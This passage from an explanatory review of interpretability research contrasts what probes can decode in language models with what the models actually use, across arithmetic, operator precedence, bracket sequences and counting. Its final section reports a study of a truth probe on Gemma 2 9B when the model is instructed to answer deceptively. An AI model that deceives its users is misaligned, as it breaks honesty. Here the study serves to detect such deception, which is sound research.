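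This standard is easier to meet than accuracy on unseen examples, because with thousands of problems even small differences between averages are statistically significant. Decodability in this sense is also almost unavoidable, because the quantities determine one another.

### Reading one quantity through another

A probe for the answer's last digit can work even if the model has no separate code for that digit. The last digit is 1 whenever the product of the units digits is 1, 21 or 81. If $m_k$ is the average vector over problems in which that product is $k$, and $n_k$ is the number of those problems, the average vector for a last digit of 1 is

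$$\frac{n_1 m_1 + n_{21} m_{21} + n_{81} m_{81}}{n_1 + n_{21} + n_{81}}$$

The average for a last digit of 2 is likewise a mixture of the averages for products 2, 12, 32, 42 and 72. Even if the model represents only the product, these mixtures will generally differ, so a probe can use the difference to predict the last digit. Kumar and colleagues found that the directions for most pairs of quantities were closer than chance would predict. The average share of such pairs ranged from 78% to 91% across the models and tasks.

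Before testing for this overlap, they fitted shapes to each quantity. For a value $q$ and a period $T$, with $\omega = 2\pi/T$, a circle has coordinates $\cos\omega q$ and $\sin\omega q$. A helix adds $q$ itself, which stretches the circle into a corkscrew. A "ribbon" adds $q\cos\omega q$ and $q\sin\omega q$ to the helix, which makes the corkscrew widen or narrow. A torus combines two circles with different periods. They compared the shapes using a statistical score that favours a good fit and penalises flexibility.

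The ribbon fitted best in 1,208 of 1,457 cases and the torus in 230. In all 338 of the most clear-cut comparisons, one of these two fitted best. Kumar and colleagues see the ribbon as a refinement of the helix that earlier researchers reported. But a ribbon includes the helix as a special case, and with thousands of data points the penalty for two extra terms is small. Any consistent departure from a perfect helix could therefore make the ribbon score better, even if the true shape was not among those compared.

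The ownership test then asks whether a shape survives without the related quantities. For the last digit of a product, these are the two numbers, their units digits, the product of those digits, and the carry. The researchers delete all the directions that a probe would use for the related quantities and fit the shape again. If $g$ is the shape's lead over a smooth curve with no waves, and $g^{\perp}$ is its lead after the deletion, then

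$$\Delta = g - g^{\perp}$$

They call the shape *owned* if $\Delta$ is negative, meaning the evidence for the shape got stronger, and *inherited* otherwise. Including the two adjusted versions of the vectors that they also analysed, they reached 1,330 verdicts, of which 253 (19%) were owned and 1,077 (81%) were inherited.

Under this strict rule, a shape counts as inherited if deleting the related directions weakens the evidence for it at all, even if the shape is still clearly present. That deletion may also remove part of the quantity's own code.

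For some quantities, the test was almost certain to return the verdict "inherited". If a model had a separate direction for the answer's last digit, the average vectors for the products 21 and 12 would differ along that direction, because their last digits differ. The test would therefore treat the direction as part of the code for the product and delete it. All 30 verdicts on the last digit of a product were "inherited", as Kumar and colleagues expected from the arithmetic. These verdicts don't show that the models lack a code for the last digit.

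The sum of two tens digits shows why an owned verdict is more informative. In 23 + 17, this sum is 2 + 1 = 3. Neither tens digit determines the sum alone, so the test would delete the whole shape only if the model represented the sum by just adding its codes for the two digits. Deleting the directions for both digits in layer 20 of GPT-J removed 70% of the variation, but the evidence for a ribbon almost doubled. This suggests that the model has computed the sum in some form.

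### What the interventions changed

To test for use, Kumar and colleagues ablated the directions of each shape, at most five of them. They also patched these directions with values from another problem. For comparison, they repeated each intervention on five random sets of the same number of directions. A shape counted as causally active if ablating it changed the correct answer's logit by at least 0.5 more than the random ablations did. (A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities.)

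Ablating all the directions that a probe uses lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points. Ablating only the shape's directions lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. For the sum of tens digits in GPT-J, accuracy started at 99.6%, and the two ablations lowered it by 56.6 and 35.5 points.

Owned shapes were causally active in 41% of cases and inherited shapes in 42%, so an effect on the answer doesn't show which quantity is responsible. If the last digit and the product of the units digits share directions, an ablation aimed at one also damages the other.

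*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports a similar overlap in reasoning. Someone might accept "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, although it does not follow from the premises. The models in that study represent validity and plausibility along similar directions, and shifting their vectors along the direction for one biases their judgements of the other.

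Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests. Of the 253 owned shapes, 103 were causally active, and 46 of those also met the strictest standard for identifying a shape. The cases aren't independent, since they come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity. The strict rules for shape and ownership partly explain the low count, so the count doesn't mean the models use only 3% of what a probe can read.

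Decodability and use differ most clearly in the early layers. In Llama, all six of the main quantities for addition were decodable at layers 4 and 8, but ablating the shapes identified there did not change accuracy when rounded to one decimal place. At layer 16, the same kind of ablation lowered accuracy by 12.8 points, and ablating all the probe's directions lowered it by 28.3. The early ablations may have left accuracy unchanged because later layers can still copy the numbers from earlier tokens.

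The random control also uses nine directions, but nine random directions out of 4,096 hold about 0.2% of the variation on average, far less than nine chosen because the data vary along them. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from making a larger change to the vector. The dormant-pathway illusion is less of a concern because the method chooses directions along which the averages differ, and a dormant direction hardly varies.

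The study also covers only the final equals sign, so a quantity that the model uses at an earlier token could appear inactive. It includes only problems that the model answered correctly, so it can't show whether a misread digit explains a wrong answer. For multiplication, it uses only the 3,023 pairs of numbers whose product is a single token in all three models, which excludes most large products. An ownership verdict also depends on the list of related quantities. If the researchers left one out, a shape that belongs to it could count as owned by the quantity being tested. They wrote lists for only 46 of the 108 quantities.

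### A helix or a collection of heuristics

None of this establishes how the models get from 23 and 17 to 40. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that they add by rotation, much like the small networks trained on modular addition. In this account, a model places each number on a helix with several periods at once:

$$a \;\mapsto\; \left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

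On the circle with period 10, 23 is at 0.3 of a turn and 17 is at 0.7. Together they make one full turn, so the sum ends in 0. On the circle with period 100, they are at 0.23 and 0.17, which add up to 0.40, the position of 40. The number 140 is at the same place as 40 on both circles, but the first coordinate, which grows with the number, separates them. The method needs no separate step for carrying.

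According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for the two numbers into a helix for the sum. Layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads then convert the sum's helix into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, the nine coordinates of the sum's helix fitted the vectors at the last token better than 27 directions from principal component analysis. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this compelling evidence that the models they studied use the Clock algorithm.

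This is good evidence that the models represent the *sum* on a helix. But the sum is the result of the calculation, and other procedures could also put it on a helix. In small networks, the Clock and Pizza algorithms both start with numbers on circles and end with the right answer.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) propose instead that models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They classified individual neurons by the problems that activate them and the answers they promote. One neuron in layer 30 most raises the scores of the tokens 5, 05 and 005. They classified it partly as a detector for results from 4 to 6.

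Several such neurons could together pick out the answer to 23 + 17, although none could do so alone. Suppose one promotes every answer from 35 to 45, another promotes answers ending in 0, and a third promotes even answers. Only 40 gets a boost from all three. A model with enough neurons of this sort could add correctly without any general procedure.

The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 0 will be most active at one point on the circle with period 10. A neuron that responds to sums from 35 to 45 will be active along a short stretch of the circle with period 100. Many neurons like these could together produce a helix. Kumar and colleagues treat both the waves and the heuristics as possible explanations for the shapes they found.

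The accounts differ on how uniform the process is. If a model adds by rotation, moving its representation of 23 one step along the helix, to 24, should raise the answer by 1 whatever the other number is. If it relies on heuristics, the same change should work for some numbers and fail for others, depending on which neurons respond to them. Wrong answers should also cluster in particular ranges, but a study that includes only correct answers cannot check for this clustering.

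### When sums and carries become readable

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained linear probes on every layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct to see at which layers different kinds of information appear. The probes read the last token of a prompt such as "Calculate: 66+75 = ".

The first probes to improve were those for the form of the problem, which distinguish whether the first number is larger than, smaller than, or equal to the second. Probes for carries in three-digit sums began to improve steadily around layer 14 and were almost perfect by layer 19. Probes for the digits of the answer reached a stable, high accuracy only after about layer 28.

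Yan also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vector from an earlier layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. The correct first token always became the top prediction somewhere between layers 23 and 32.

This order is consistent with a model that works out the carries before the answer, and Yan considers it evidence of calculation rather than rote pattern matching. But heuristics could produce the same order. Yan changed none of the model's vectors and explicitly makes no causal claims. A carry may become readable at layer 14 because the model is about to use it, or because information about the digits that determine it has just reached the last token.

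The order also depends on how the researcher designs the probe. Yan trained other probes on narrow ranges of sums, such as 500 to 509, which were highly accurate from about layer 19. If the ten classes in each range were the ten individual sums, those probes could already read the last digit, since only that digit separates 503 from 507. The general probe for last digits became reliable about nine layers later, perhaps because it needs a code for each digit that works across all sums.

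Yan found some evidence of such a shared code. A probe trained on the hundreds digit of sums was up to about 90% accurate on subtraction and 80% on multiplication, compared with 10% for guessing. This is evidence that the probe transfers between operations, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

Kumar and colleagues could decode carries at layer 4 of a Llama model closely related to Yan's, but Yan's probes for carries were still close to chance at that layer. The two studies used different tasks, models and standards. Kumar and colleagues looked for any reliable difference between averages, whereas Yan measured accuracy on new problems.

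### The order of operations

The expressions 2(x+3) and 2x+3 differ in their order of operations. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025), Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues studied how Llama 3.2 3B handles this order in expressions with three numbers, such as 2 + 3 * 3 and (2 + 3) * 4. They wrote 8,547 such expressions and kept the 4,401 that the model answered correctly.

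To evaluate 2 + 3 × 3, the model should first compute 3 × 3 = 9. In 63.6% of the expressions, the logit lens ranked the intermediate result first somewhere between layers 16 and 27. It would help to know how often the result of the *wrong* first step, here 2 + 3 = 5, appears. If 5 appeared almost as often as 9, the model might only be listing plausible numbers.

They also trained a probe on the vector at each operator, just after the first attention step, to predict whether the model should apply that operator first or second. It was 100% accurate. But three written features are enough for a perfect score:

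$$\text{score} = 2I - 2O + m$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the operator is inside the brackets, $O$ is 1 if the other operator is, and each is 0 otherwise. The term $m$ is 1 for multiplication and division and −1 for addition and subtraction. The score is positive exactly when the operator is evaluated first.

This shortcut is valid, unlike digit matching, because brackets and operators determine the order of operations. The probe's success shows that the first attention step brings information about the brackets to each operator, but not that the model has a general concept of precedence. Expressions with nested brackets would be a better test, since an operator inside one pair of brackets may still have to be applied after another operator.

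Switching off attention in the first layer made 95.7% of the answers wrong. This is weak evidence about precedence, because removing that attention would disrupt almost any task that requires combining tokens.

A more specific intervention swaps some coordinates between the vectors for + and *. The correct answer to 3 + 4 * 5 is 23. Exchanging the operators themselves would give 3 * 4 + 5 = 17, while exchanging only the order in which they are applied would give (3 + 4) * 5 = 35. In several cases, the swap made the wrong-order answer the model's top choice, which suggests that it changed something specific to the order of operations. However, the researchers chose the coordinates by how much each one raised the score of that wrong answer, so the swap could work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They also give examples instead of a success rate.

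### Used but hard to read, readable but unused

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) found that nesting depth and the most recent unclosed bracket are both decodable in transformers trained on sequences of balanced brackets, but have different causal roles. A study of counting shows that a model can fail to use information that a probe decodes, and can also use information that the probe misses.

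Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, to count from one to ten black shapes. They copied the vector for one shape from an image with two shapes into an image with only that shape. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although probes could barely decode the count from such vectors. In the last layers, probes decoded the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the vectors had no effect.

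Attention probably collects the count from these patches in the middle layers and finishes by the last layer. This goes against a claim by Elazar and colleagues that a model cannot use information if a probe for it does no better than chance. The middle-layer probes were weak but not completely at chance, and they had only about 750 training images for vectors with 768 coordinates, so more data might have raised their accuracy. Even so, a researcher who relied on the probes would have looked for the count in the wrong layers.

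Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that successfully detects whether a statement is true from the vectors of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, when the model is instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector down into a few active features, in this case from a list of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's direction, then by how strongly small changes in them affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

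Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random ones changed 1%. The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Ablating the shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers, and ablating those that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%.

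Part of the mismatch came from looking only at the probe's weights. A feature can align well with the probe and still be inactive on most statements. When the researchers also considered how active each feature was, the 16 features they selected changed 17.6% of the answers. The probe's direction therefore contained features that the model uses, but its largest weights identified them poorly.
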